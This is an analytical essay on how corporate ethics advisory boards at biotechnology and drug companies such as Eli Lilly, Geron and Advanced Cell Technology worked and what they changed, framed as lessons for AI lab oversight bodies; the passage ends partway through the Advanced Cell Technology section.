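# What corporate ethics advisory boards in biotechnology teach about AI lab oversight bodies

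## What are company ethics boards, and why compare biotechnology with AI?

An ethics advisory board is a group that a company appoints to advise it on ethical questions, with no legal power over the company's decisions. Drug and biotechnology companies began appointing them in the 1990s, when their scientists were moving into genetic testing, cloning and research on human embryos. According to *Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (Brian, 2012), the first at a for-profit company was set up in the mid-1990s by the head of research at SmithKline Beecham, a drug maker now part of GlaxoSmithKline. In March 1999, MIT Technology Review's *Ethics for Hire* quoted the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who had advised Pfizer on how to market Viagra, as saying, "Everywhere I turn, I see companies setting up ethics advisory boards". Technology companies took up the idea in the 2010s, and frontier AI labs, the companies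 that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a mix of trusts, directors' committees, advisory councils and outside auditors.

Companies working on stem cells and companies building language models have been in much the same position, though the technologies have little in common. Both do privately funded research that alarms much of the public, before legislators have decided what to allow, and both choose some of the people who advise them on whether that research is right. Biotechnology companies reached this position about twenty years earlier, so it is possible to see which of their boards lasted and, in a few cases, what those boards changed.

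### Why biotechnology companies appointed their own ethicists

In the 1970s, US federal rules barred funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, until a government panel had acted on it. That panel, the Ethics Advisory Board of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), concluded in 1979 that the research was acceptable. The government disbanded it the next year, before it had approved a single application. The rules still required a board's approval, so the result, as the Guttmacher Institute recounts, was a de facto moratorium on federal money for studies of early human embryos. Company boards later took the same name but had nothing like this power, because a company's research continues even if it dissolves its ethics advisory board.

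Congress removed the requirement in the early 1990s, and grant applications began to reach the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. According to BioWorld, the NIH had funded no embryo research since 1980. In September 1994, an NIH panel recommended that the government fund research on embryos left over from fertility treatment and, in some cases, the creation of embryos for research. President Clinton rejected the second proposal at once. Congress went much further in January 1996, when it attached a clause to a spending bill that bars the use of federal health funds to create human embryos for research or to support research that destroys them. The clause is now called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, after the two representatives who wrote it. Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* stresses that the clause cut off federal funding but did not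 ban the experiments themselves.

So the experiments continued with private money. The Congressional Research Service found that embryo research took place mainly at the country's 300 or more IVF clinics, and that much of it aimed to make IVF work better. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin created the first line of human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of cell in the body. A company called Geron sponsored the work and convened its own ethics advisory board that September.

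Private funding mattered because much American oversight of research ethics comes with public funding. In September 1999, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (1999) described how few rules applied to companies working without public money. Most states placed no legal limits on how human stem cells were made, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations did not cover research at such an early stage. The commission, a panel that advised the president, proposed a national body to review every federally funded project that derived or used the cells. It asked private sponsors only to submit to the same review voluntarily. NIH (1999) similarly argued that December that federal funding would bring oversight that would be lacking if all the money were private. NIH had an interest in making this argument because it would have distributed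 the funds, but it was right about the law. In most of the United States, a company could make and destroy human embryos without consulting any outside committee.

The funding ban explains less about the large drug companies, whose boards dealt with genetic testing and clinical trials. Brian gives two further causes. The first is public controversy, which each of the three companies in her study faced or expected around the time it set up its board, though the companies tended to deny or play down the connection. The second is the lack of a prominent national forum for such questions, after abortion politics had wrecked the last commission that Congress created. This second cause fits SmithKline Beecham's board reasonably well but the stem cell companies badly, because President Clinton had established the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in October 1995 and it was deliberating on stem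 cells in public by 1999. There was still no forum with any power over those companies, and Brian notes that industry is always eager to avoid new regulation. An ethics board could be both a sincere attempt to fill that gap and a way to persuade legislators that they didn't need to fill it themselves.

### Four kinds of oversight body

People often speak of "ethics boards" as though they were all one thing. They differ most in what they can do.

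An ethics advisory board makes recommendations that a company's managers may accept or reject. Its members are usually outsiders, though most members of the Bioethics Committee at the drug company Eli Lilly were employees. In *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006) describe a typical outside board at Affymetrix, a genetics company, where a member recalled asking managers whether anything was wrong with a particular deal.

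The standard American example of a review committee with the legal power to block research is the institutional review board (IRB). US rules require an IRB's approval before most federally funded or FDA-regulated research on people. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, traces the requirement to a law Congress passed in 1974. The press had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin. The law covered institutions that applied for federal health research money. The FDA has separate rules for research on the products it regulates, and those also bind companies that pay for their own drug trials.

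An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Under the FDA's rules as of June 2026, given in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, the committee can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it by a majority vote of the members present. It must review each study again at least once a year, and it can suspend one that breaks the IRB's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Most importantly, the institution's managers may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. In 1999, a company could derive stem cells from an embryo without anyone's permission, although it needed a committee's permission to give volunteers an experimental drug.

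An IRB decides whether to veto a study by weighing the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Under the FDA's rules, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. Most worries about cloning concerned these long-range effects, and most worries about AI do too. Company ethics boards could discuss them but could not compel the company to do anything. Advanced Cell Technology, a small cloning and stem cell company in Massachusetts, modelled its board's membership on an IRB's but gave the board no veto.

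In company law, a board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has delegated a task and, often, legal power. A committee with that power can overrule managers, which an adviser cannot do. But committee members have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders, and this may conflict with the interests of everyone else.

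An outside auditor is a separate organisation that checks a company's conduct against a stated standard. Auditors can decline to vouch for the company, but they do not halt projects. How much a bad report harms the company depends on who reads it and whether a law or contract penalises the company for it.

### Four properties and a test

Boards of the same kind can still differ greatly, mostly in their independence, authority, access and disclosure. Independence is the degree to which members' appointment, pay, removal and prior commitments are free of the company's control. Authority is what the board can make the company do or stop doing, by law, contract, corporate charter or public pressure. Access is what the company tells the board, and how early. Disclosure is what the board or the company tells the public about the board's members, advice and results.

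A body can have strong authority but poor disclosure, as IRBs do. Brian describes them as working behind closed doors, with members whose names nobody knows. A body can also have some authority without having a veto. The National Commission of 1974 to 1978, which drew up the principles behind US rules for research on people, could not make law, but its charter required federal agencies to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Brian thinks this is why its reports were more likely to lead quickly to legislation than those of any later federal bioethics commission. A company could easily give its own advisers the same right to a response.

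At the end of the 1990s, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Institute for Civil Society considered how a company's ethics board could have some influence. Their conclusions, which appear in Counterbalance's *Private Sector Oversight*, touch on all four properties. They recommended that the board have access early enough to review ethical questions while the research is starting up. To keep the board independent, its members should come from several disciplines and from the local community, and should take little or no pay. The board should also share its findings with other companies. They proposed nothing on authority, and wrote that there was no guarantee a company would follow findings it disliked.

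Independence, authority, access and disclosure are means to an end, and a body could score well on all four without making any difference. A blunter test is what the company did differently because of the body, and whether the change lasted. A body is consequential if it led the company to change, delay or drop something it would otherwise have done, and decorative if the company can point to it but nobody can identify anything it changed.

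Passing the test takes more than a record of good advice. Mackie and colleagues report that an ethics consultant to Sciona, a start-up that sold health and diet information based on genetic tests, encouraged the company to rethink its direct-to-consumer sales. Counting that as a consequence would require evidence that is rare: what Sciona then did, whether it would have done so anyway (regulators and critics may have been raising the same concern), and whether it was still doing so a few years later.

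The test is open to objection. Brian points out that there are no agreed criteria for judging these boards, and the companies used other criteria or none. Eli Lilly counted its ethics consultations and surveyed the staff who had requested them, while SmithKline Beecham's executives admitted that they had no criteria. The test will also miss some boards that mattered. A board set up for broad discussion may do its job without changing any decision, and a board that reviews a sound plan may rightly leave it alone. Managers who expect a refusal may drop a project before the board hears of it, and that influence would be almost impossible to see from outside. But a company cannot pass the test merely by appointing distinguished people.

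### How good the evidence is

Nobody has measured very well whether even institutional review boards (IRBs) work, though they have had legal force for half a century. About 2,300 of them operate in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that one of the two responsible agencies aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, while the other, the FDA, averaged 133. Neither had assessed how well IRB review protects people, and they had no validated measure for doing so. By December 2025 the agencies had consulted experts on how to measure effectiveness but had not adopted a new method. In an undercover GAO test reported in 2009, one of three commercial IRBs approved a study of a fictitious medical device.

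Research on company ethics boards is even thinner. Mackie and colleagues conducted more than 100 interviews at 13 bioscience companies, only two of which relied mainly on an ethics advisory board. They approached 19 companies already known for interesting ways of handling ethics, and six declined. They hoped to judge how effective each method was, but gave up because too few of the companies had evaluated their own methods. Each company also approved its case study before publication. A 2020 review, *Ethical decision-making in biopharmaceutical research and development*, found no other survey of how the industry makes ethical decisions. It missed Brian's 2012 dissertation, which Arizona State University approved in October 2011.

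That dissertation remains the main study of the boards. Brian conducted over 40 interviews, mostly about SmithKline Beecham, Advanced Cell Technology and Eli Lilly, which she chose because their boards differed. At each company she began with one well-placed person, who helped her reach the others. She also spoke to a few members of other companies' boards, and to journalists and bioethicists who had observed from outside.

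She writes, "I know very little that actually happened within the committees." She attended no meetings and read no minutes, though she heard the chairman of Advanced Cell Technology's board read aloud the minutes of its first meeting. No scientist or executive then working at that company would talk to her. Eli Lilly chose whom she could interview and allowed her fifteen minutes with its chief medical officer. At SmithKline Beecham, her only executive source was George Poste, who had founded the board. That board had not met for more than a decade, and its members' memories of it sometimes conflicted. She never spoke to a scientist whose work a board had directly affected.

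Brian doubts that fuller access would have changed her analysis much. That is reasonable given her purpose, because she wanted to know what members and executives thought they were doing, and their own accounts are the best evidence of that. But the missing papers matter a great deal for judging whether the boards had any effect. Minutes and project records, read together, might show whether a plan changed after the board discussed it. Interviews with people who gave their time to a board, and mostly enjoyed it, cannot show that, and Brian herself noticed significant gaps between how members saw their work and the effect it appeared to have.

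The evidence on the two industries is also biased in different directions. When a board quietly talks a company out of a bad idea, there is little public record of it, because the company doesn't want to advertise the idea and the members have usually promised confidentiality, whereas a resignation makes the news. Much of what we know about the biotechnology boards comes from their own members and founders, while much of what we know about the technology companies' panels comes from press coverage of their collapse, so a direct comparison would probably favor biotechnology.

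## What did the ethics boards of large drug companies do?

In the early 1990s, SmithKline Beecham was investing heavily in genetics. A $125 million deal in 1993 gave it 7% of Human Genome Sciences, a company that was identifying human genes, and the right to develop drugs from the results. George Poste, SmithKline Beecham's head of research, thought the company should not work through the ethical questions alone, so he set up an Ethics and Public Policy Board with the chief executive's permission. Eli Lilly created its Bioethics Committee in 1999, after a scandal over the people it recruited for drug trials. Poste's board could discuss nearly anything but had no task, while Lilly's committee answered practical questions from research staff and did not deal with the rest of the business.

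### A seminar at SmithKline Beecham

Poste recruited ten men, most of them eminent scholars. They included the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the bioethicist John Harris, the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin and Sir David Weatherall, an authority on inherited blood disorders. They met for two days three times a year, alternating between the United States and Britain. The company paid them but never publicised the board, even when some members suggested it.

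Poste set the agenda and led the meetings. A company scientist, a member or an invited guest opened with a presentation, and then each member gave his opinion. In the general discussion that followed, members pressed the company's people to defend their positions. Nobody tried to reach a consensus. Poste told Brian that he wanted to catch the company's blind spots and to know whether it was reading the public debate correctly on subjects such as genetic testing and genetically modified organisms. One member called the board a "high powered seminar" and said it had no purpose.

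Executives and members agreed that the board rarely, if ever, gave specific advice that affected the company's research. This was because members knew too little about the company's projects to recommend anything, not because the company had overruled them. The bioethicist Glenn McGee described a possible exception in 2003, writing that the company had held special ethics hearings to find an acceptable way of presenting embryonic stem cell research. No member Brian interviewed remembered the hearings, and Poste did not answer her emails about them.

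A dispute over a genetic test shows the limits of this kind of discussion. Hemochromatosis is a common inherited disorder in which iron builds up in the body. In the late 1990s, SmithKline Beecham's laboratory business held a licence to patents on the gene responsible, and it enforced them aggressively against other laboratories that offered the test. The price of testing rose significantly. Brian cites a 2002 estimate by Merz and colleagues that 30% fewer laboratories offered the test than would have without the patents.

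The board discussed gene patents. One member recalled that he and some others had wanted to limit the patents' scope and leave as much as possible open to researchers, especially in cancer, while the company's side had stressed the need to raise money for research. No member recalled discussing hemochromatosis, though after more than ten years they may have forgotten. If they did not discuss it, the board was debating gene patents in general while the company enforced the hemochromatosis patents, and nothing in the board's design would have brought that enforcement to its attention.

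The executives had no formal way of judging the board, but they told Brian they had asked themselves whether the company had avoided obvious mistakes, was better informed, and had contributed to public policy. They thought it had done well on all three. The first claim is hard to accept after the patent dispute, unless they did not regard that as a mistake. For the third, they could point to Poste's 1999 paper on biobanks (stores of human tissue and genetic data), which was later quoted in the House of Lords. Poste was the only named author, and although Brian thinks the board's discussions may have influenced him, nobody can say which of his arguments came from them.

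The board may have had more effect on its members than on the company. One member believed that SmithKline Beecham benefited mainly because he and his colleagues came to understand the industry's point of view and could reflect it in their writing and teaching. Brian concludes that Poste also wanted this.

She found no evidence that the board had any measurable effect inside the company, though she allows that it might have influenced individual scientists and managers. The company never publicized the board, so it hardly served to improve the company's public image either. The board ended when SmithKline Beecham became part of GlaxoSmithKline and Poste left.

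### From a scandal to a committee at Eli Lilly

In November 1996, the Wall Street Journal reported on its front page that Lilly was testing drugs on homeless men in Indianapolis. These were Phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people, which are done to learn whether it is safe and how much to give. The newspaper interviewed twelve homeless participants, and all admitted to drinking heavily just before and after the trials. The FDA had rebuked Lilly in 1994 for recruiting alcoholics.

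Lilly said that using homeless volunteers did not threaten the integrity of its trials, according to The Seattle Times' *Drug Firm Defends Use Of Homeless As Subjects In Pharmaceutical Tests* (1996). Company officials also argued that people with full-time jobs could not spare the time, The Minnesota Daily later reported. Lilly paid volunteers $85 a day plus room and board, and about 6 to 8% of them were homeless.

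Bruce Jennings of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that Lilly gave money to, proposed a general study of research on homeless and other vulnerable people. Lilly instead hired four consultants to examine its own trials: Jennings, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, Robert Levine of Yale and Eleanor Kinney. Jennings suspected that Lilly wanted to limit the study to its own operations, perhaps to avoid comparison with other companies.

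The four interviewed trial staff, volunteers, members of the local IRB and charities for the homeless, and gave Lilly a confidential 80-page report. Under their agreement, they could publish their general conclusions but not the details of Lilly's operation. In a 2002 article, they argued that companies should not exclude homeless people as a group from trials. The Salvation Army and others had persuaded them that trials gave homeless people a chance to earn money and that the freedom to take part mattered.

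Critics often cite the article as a case of a drug company buying the ethical advice it wants. Lilly did arrange the interviews, although one of the four told Brian that several of the people they met were quite critical of the company. Jennings himself later raised a better objection, that the article had assumed a very good background system for protecting research subjects. If that system is weak, a homeless man's freedom to enrol is worth much less.

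There is little evidence that Lilly changed its trials because of the report. The consultants had suggested that it offer volunteers addiction counselling, job-search training and education. Lilly did not do so, and it did not tell the consultants whether it had adopted their other recommendations. The clearest result of their work was the Bioethics Committee, made up of senior Lilly staff and two paid outside members, Beauchamp and Levine.

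For years, hardly anyone used Lilly's bioethics committee. *A Pharmaceutical Bioethics Consultation Service* (Van Campen, Allen and colleagues, 2015), the first detailed account of such a service at a drug company, reports zero to five consultations a year between 1999 and 2007. Tim Garnett became the committee's chair when he became chief medical officer in 2008. He realized he would not have time to revive it and passed the job to Donald Therasse, the head of patient safety. Therasse hired Luann Van Campen, a Lilly employee with a master's degree in bioethics, to work on it full-time.

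### How Lilly's consultations work

Van Campen borrowed a tiered system from Roche, another drug company, so that the whole committee would not have to meet over every question. An employee with an ethical problem first checks Lilly's written policies and asks colleagues. If that does not settle it, the employee sends the question to the bioethics staff, who decide how complicated it is and how much of the company it affects.

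Simple questions go to Tier 1, where a staff bioethicist and the committee's chair work out an answer. Broader ones go to Tier 2, where the committee's internal members discuss them with the employee's team at a monthly meeting. The hardest questions and those with company-wide consequences go to Tier 3, where the two outside ethicists join the discussion at quarterly meetings. Lilly soon added a Tier 0 for questions that an existing document could answer. After a Tier 2 or 3 consultation, the team receives a written analysis and recommendations, which it does not have to follow.

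Van Campen and colleagues give an invented example of the questions they receive. A team plans to test an antidepressant on children aged 7 to 11, half of whom will get a placebo. Recruitment in the United States and France looks slow, so the team considers adding sites in Indonesia, where doctors have no equivalent drug. The questions are whether sick children there should receive a placebo and whether they will be able to get the drug when the trial ends. Poste's board could have spent two days discussing research in poor countries without having to answer either question, but at Lilly someone planning a trial was waiting for a reply.

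Demand rose once the tiers were in place and the company had publicised the service to its staff. The committee and its staff handled 5 consultations in 2008, 51 in 2013, and 189 in total over the six years. The average time to give advice fell from 35 days to 7. Informed consent was the most common subject. In every year from 2009, at least half of the consultations were only about whether Lilly should do something, rather than how. Van Campen had told Brian that such questions were a sign that colleagues took the committee seriously. She has a point, because the answer can be no, but Lilly has not published how often it was.

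The evidence on what teams did with the advice is weaker. When Brian studied the program, Lilly had sent its follow-up survey to 18 people, and the 5 who replied all said they had followed the advice. Over four years, Lilly sent out 129 surveys and got 40 back. In those replies, 29 people reported following the advice completely, 9 partially, and nobody reported ignoring it. Van Campen and colleagues describe this as 73% full implementation, but it is only 22% of the people surveyed, and those who disliked the advice may have been less likely to reply. Lilly did not otherwise check what happened after a consultation. Van Campen and all three colleagues were current or retired Lilly employees with shares in the company, and they acknowledge most of these limits.

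Even a perfect response rate would not show that the advice changed anything, because a team can truthfully report that it followed advice to carry on as planned. Van Campen and colleagues mention that recommendations can create unplanned work, delay and cost, which suggests that some of them changed something. But consultations are confidential, and the paper gives no real case in which a reader could compare a plan before and after. Lilly's service probably made small differences, and is much more likely to have done so than Poste's board, but the published figures do not prove it.

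The committee also wrote company policy. When a scientist asked which stem cells Lilly's rules allowed researchers to use, Van Campen worked with the scientist to revise the company's position, and Lilly adopted the result. Van Campen considered this a model for other new technologies. Garnett was less sure that it had changed anyone's work, because Lilly did little stem cell research and most of the people doing it had helped write the revised position. Beauchamp helped draft the ethical standard for Lilly's clinical trials, which could have had a wider effect because the trials ran in more than 50 countries. Brian gives no example of a trial that Lilly ran differently as a result.

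### Zyprexa and the limits of the remit

The committee dealt with research because the 1996 scandal had been about research. Therasse said his staff had neither the expertise nor the time to cover the business side too. Beauchamp told Brian there was "an absolute firewall" between research and marketing. He regretted this because he thought most of the ethical conflicts were about marketing.

Lilly's largest scandal of the period arose on the other side of that divide, in its marketing of Zyprexa. The FDA had approved the drug for conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar mania, and companies may not promote drugs for unapproved, or off-label, uses. In January 2009, Lilly agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and admitted that it had promoted Zyprexa to treat dementia in elderly people between September 1999 and March 2001. Lilly also founded its Bioethics Committee in 1999. Prosecutors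 alleged that off-label promotion continued until at least November 2003, and that managers had trained the sales force to disregard the law.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion to Resolve Allegations* divides the $1.415 billion total into a criminal fine of $515 million, a forfeiture of $100 million and up to $800 million to settle civil claims. The fine was then the largest any single company had received in a U.S. criminal case.

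Lilly's ethicists did almost nothing about Zyprexa, and letting them review marketing might not have helped much. Their committee took questions from staff who were unsure what was right, but the rule against off-label promotion was already clear. A sales manager who was knowingly breaking it would have had no reason to ask for a consultation.

Former Lilly sales representatives did challenge the promotion. They brought four lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and they received almost $79 million. The settlement also added a different kind of oversight of marketing by requiring a committee of Lilly's directors to review the company's compliance program every year for five years and certify that it was effective. Lilly could have lost its business with Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health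 insurers, for a serious breach.

The settlement also became a reason not to expand the ethicists' remit. In 2013, Therasse and Van Campen appeared at a bioethics conference with Beauchamp and Levine. Howard Brody, a critic of the industry, described the session in *Pharma Issues at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities Annual Meeting* (2013). The two outside ethicists said business ethics had not been on the committee's agenda. Therasse thought the program might take it up in a few years, but said the staff who would do the work were fully occupied with the government's requirements. Brody harshly criticized the company for being too busy complying with an ethics settlement to think more about ethics.

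### What the programs look like now

Some people in the industry have since argued that bioethics should not be limited to research. *Considerations for applying bioethics norms to a biopharmaceutical industry setting* (Van Campen, Poplazarova and colleagues, 2021) extends it to the sale and clinical use of drugs. Van Campen, who had by then left Lilly, wrote the paper with Therasse and people from several other drug companies. They still regard selling as mainly a matter for business ethics, but would bring in bioethics where a commercial decision could affect how doctors and patients use a product.

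Lilly seems to have moved in this direction and then part of the way back. In July 2024, Eli Lilly's *Research Ethics* described the program as part of the company's ethics and compliance organisation and listed commercialisation among the challenges it addressed. By July 2026, Lilly's *Bioethics* said that the chief medical officer was overseeing the program again and that it focused on research and development. Lilly gives no reason for the change, and neither account gives an example of a marketing plan the committee reviewed. The committee still has outside members. Lilly also has a global procedure that sets bioethics requirements for the whole organisation, so at least some of the program's work is now part of the company's ordinary rules.

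Merck KGaA, a German company separate from the American Merck, has done more to combine broad discussion with practical work. Bionity's *Merck Establishes Expert Advisory Panel for Bioethical Issues* (2011) reported the first meeting of the company's panel of outside experts, which was to advise on discovering and developing new products. The panel still exists, and according to *Bioethics (Entity Specific)*, part of Merck KGaA's reporting for 2025, the executive board appoints its members, two senior managers lead it, and any employee can suggest a topic.

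The panel has advised on policies that bind the whole company, including one that forbids heritable changes to the genes of human embryos, eggs or sperm. The policy also limits what Merck KGaA will do as a supplier of gene-editing tools, so it covers commercial decisions that Lilly's committee probably would not have seen. The panel's influence on the policy is uncertain, because the policy draws on Germany's Embryo Protection Act and the company might have written something similar without outside advice. A separate committee of the company's own experts has the power to approve individual stem cell projects, but no projects needed its approval at the time of the report.

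In January 2021, Merck KGaA (2021) announced a second, similar panel for data and algorithms. Its first jobs were to write a code of digital ethics and to advise Syntropy, a joint venture with the data company Palantir that helped cancer centres and other institutions organise and share medical data. Syntropy wanted to know whether it was responsible for how the centres protected their patients' data. According to Merck KGaA's *Digital Ethics*, the panel advised it to check its partners' reputations regularly, consult patients' representatives and develop new standards of consent. The company does not report whether Syntropy followed this advice.

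Merck KGaA also has too many projects for a panel to review. One of its data units works on more than 700 applications, which change constantly, so the company built a partly automated check that scores each project for ethical risk and suggests ways to reduce it. Staff can refer the hardest cases to the panel. Every new project in the company's life science business has gone through the check since January 2024, and in 2025 the company extended it to human resources and digital health. The check solves the same problem as Lilly's tiers but introduces a new weakness, because the outside experts may never hear of a project that the software wrongly scores as safe. Merck KGaA planned to develop measures of the check's progress in 2026, after two years of use.

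One clear change followed the digital panel's advice. Merck KGaA's *Digital Ethics (Entity Specific)* reports that in 2025 the panel discussed software that automatically records and transcribes online meetings, and warned that employees might not know why the company was keeping the recordings, for how long, or who could see them. It says the company then introduced a rule that deletes them after four weeks. The company's privacy lawyers might have asked for a limit anyway, since European law already restricts how long companies may keep personal data. The stakes were also low, and the rule cost the company very little. Still, it is possible to name the question, the advice and the rule that followed, which Brian could not do for any meeting of Poste's board, despite its eminent members.

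## What did the ethics boards of the stem cell companies do?

Scientists usually obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying a human embryo that is a few days old. In therapeutic cloning, they make the embryo by removing the genes from an egg and fusing it with a patient's cell. This is meant to produce stem cells that match the patient, so the patient's body should not reject them.

Stem cell research was a side issue for Eli Lilly, but Geron and Advanced Cell Technology had staked much of their business on it, so their ethics boards had to deal with the companies' most controversial work. In *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves*, Elias (2001) counted three US companies working with human embryonic stem cells in July 2001: these two and the Jones Institute for Reproductive Medicine. All three had ethics boards, but none had to follow its board's advice.

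### Geron's board and its six conditions

Geron entered the field in 1995 and funded work in three university laboratories, including James Thomson's, according to Thomas Okarma's testimony in *Stem Cells* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2003). Its ethics board did not meet until July 1998.

Accounts differ on who founded the board. *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004) credits Okarma, then vice president of research and development, and explains that Geron's executives expected the research to stir up public debate. Michael West, who left Geron in 1998 for Advanced Cell Technology, told Brian that he had started setting up the board after meeting theologians in Berkeley in 1994. He never attended a board meeting, but he says the head of Geron later phoned to thank him for it. Both accounts may be right, since West could have had the idea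 and Okarma could have recruited the members. In that case, Geron funded the research for about three years after West had started work on an ethics board.

The board had five members: Karen Lebacqz, Michael Mendiola, Ted Peters, Ernlé Young and Laurie Zoloth-Dorfman. All had training in both secular bioethics and religious ethics. They had no staff. At their second meeting, in September 1998, they wrote a statement of six conditions that research on embryonic stem cells would have to meet. Lebacqz had drafted it the night before, and her colleagues had about five hours to revise it. They worked out their reasons more fully over the following months. In *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999), they reported their unanimous judgment that the research could be ethical.

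Lebacqz explained three of the conditions to President Clinton's bioethics commission in January 1999. The first was respect for the embryo, which meant using it only for very serious purposes, such as research that might lead to important treatments. Respect did not include sparing the embryo pain, because the members believed that an embryo at this stage has no physical capacity for it. Another condition was consent from the woman or couple who had provided the embryo, and Lebacqz stressed how vulnerable people can be during fertility treatment. The members had not settled whether both partners must agree. They also required researchers to work with a concern for global justice, because they feared that the treatments would never reach people in poor countries.

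Of these three, only consent gave scientists a rule to follow. The standard of respect ruled out frivolous uses of embryos, but the board had already decided that Geron's kind of research was serious enough. When a commissioner asked how the board had advised Geron to show its concern for justice, Lebacqz replied that it had not yet done so. She also said she had no illusions about how much power an advisory board had.

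Another commissioner, Alexander Capron, raised the most damaging objection, that Geron had asked for the board's judgment after Thomson had finished his experiment. Peters said this was correct. He explained that Geron had invited the members to take part as the research went along, but Thomson had succeeded sooner than expected. The board had not yet examined the fetal tissue work that Geron was sponsoring in John Gearhart's laboratory.

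Peters described a second problem. Geron first told the members that the embryos would be of low quality and unable to develop, but they later learned that the embryos could in principle have become children. So the company had misinformed its advisers about one of the most important facts in the case. The members kept their conclusion, but now argued that in practice nobody was going to implant the embryos.

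The board could not have affected how Thomson obtained his embryos, but it finished its statement before he published in November 1998. West recalled that Geron posted the conditions and the record of the board's meetings online the day the scientific papers came out. "So it looked like they really had their act together," he told Brian. West meant this as praise, but his remark also suggests that the board's most visible effect was on how the announcement looked.

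Geron's board disclosed more than SmithKline Beecham's board, which the company never publicised. According to Counterbalance, the members of Geron's board invited the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, to publish their findings together with dissenting views. Outsiders could therefore read the board's conditions and dispute them. But nobody has named an experiment that Geron changed or dropped because of those conditions.

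### A cow egg and a slow start at Advanced Cell Technology

On November 12, 1998, within days of Thomson's and Gearhart's papers, Advanced Cell Technology announced in a press release that it had created a hybrid cell by putting human material into a cow's egg. The New York Times ran a front-page story the same day. The company had not published the experiment in a scientific journal, and some people doubted it was real. The announcement was one of three reports that led President Clinton to ask the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a thorough review of stem cell research.

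West, by then the company's chief executive, paid his own way to the commission's next meeting, in Miami, and argued that keeping the work secret would have been unethical. Publicity also suited the company, which was small and always short of money. A member of its ethics board later told Brian that the company had courted the press to attract investors.

West began recruiting that board soon afterwards, and met one member, Kenneth Goodman, at a meeting of the commission. West denies that he was reacting to the uproar and says he had already started looking for people. Glenn McGee, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, received his invitation in August 1999. The board first met on August 28, 2000, at a Boston airport hotel, 21 months after the announcement about the cow egg. The dates show that West was in no hurry, but they don't settle whether he was reacting to the uproar.

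Six board members attended, along with West and Kier Olsen de Vries, who later joined the board as a community representative. Ronald Green, a professor of religion at Dartmouth College, chaired the meeting. McGee was absent. According to the minutes, they discussed how to "ethically optimize" a study of therapeutic cloning that might one day help people with diseases such as type 1 diabetes. The company had no university to review its research, so West had asked the board to do the kind of review an IRB does. Unlike Geron's advisers, the board had an actual plan to consider before the experiment began.

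### Rules for egg donors

Therapeutic cloning requires human eggs, and women who donate them take a medical risk for somebody else's research. The board had to decide which women the company could recruit, how much it could pay without tempting them to ignore the risks, and what it should tell them.

The company's lawyers objected to the consent form because they wanted donors to explicitly waive any right to share in the profits from the research. Federal rules forbid such waivers, but the lawyers pointed out that those rules did not apply to a private company. In a 2002 Hastings Center Report article, the board members replied that the rule "expresses an important ethical insight" and should apply to private research too. One member told Brian that the company had listened to them about consent. That probably means the waiver stayed out of the form, although Brian does not quote the final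 wording.

Weiss (2001), in *Firm Aims to Clone Embryos for Stem Cells*, reported that when recruiting egg donors, the company made sure they knew that their eggs were for cloning research and that they would not benefit from it. It also looked for donors in areas without fertility clinics, so that it would not compete for eggs that might otherwise help somebody have a child. Weiss was writing for the Washington Post while the experiments were under way, so his report is better evidence than memories collected years later, but his information came from the company's own scientists and advisers.

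The board also wrote rules for the laboratory, which Green summarised for Elias in July 2001. Staff had to number the eggs when they collected them, keep them in one secure place, and count, photograph and videotape them throughout the experiment. From the sixth day after activating an egg, they had to check it for growth every 12 hours, and they had to dispose of it by day 13. Two researchers other than the one running the experiment had to watch the disposal and sign the laboratory notebook.

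Elias wrote that only Advanced Cell Technology's board had written guidelines. He overlooked the six conditions that Geron's board had published two years earlier, but he was right that the two boards differed. An inspector could check whether two people had signed the notebook, as Advanced Cell Technology's guidelines required, but could not check whether a laboratory was concerned for global justice, as Geron's conditions required. However, no outside inspector existed, and Green would not give Elias the full guidelines.

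The time limit also may not have restrained the company much. Elias noted that embryonic stem cells start to specialise after about two weeks and become less useful to scientists, so the company had little reason to keep an embryo longer. The experiment the company published in November 2001 did not test the limit, because its most advanced embryo had only six cells after five days.

In 2005, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that every institution doing this research set up an oversight committee. According to California Healthline's *National Academies Panel Releases Voluntary Ethical Guidelines*, the committees were to include members of the public as well as scientific, legal and ethical experts. Brian thinks Advanced Cell Technology's board was doing the work of such a committee before any existed. But the board had no member of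 the public after De Vries left, because the other members decided not to replace her.

### The 18-month delay

West told Brian that the company had delayed its research for 18 months while the board designed the consent process. The company was small and running out of money, and it was free to ignore the board's advice. If West's account is true, the board had a much larger effect than anyone has shown for the boards at SmithKline Beecham, Eli Lilly or Geron.

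The figure is hard to reconcile with the dates. Weiss reported on July 12, 2001, only ten and a half months after the board's first meeting, that the company had started its cloning experiments. West could still be right if he was counting work that Green and others did before they met formally. Weiss also mentioned "more than a year of quiet and careful preparation", which supports a long wait of some kind. But some of that time would have passed even without an ethics board, because the company had to do preparatory work on animal cells and find donors.

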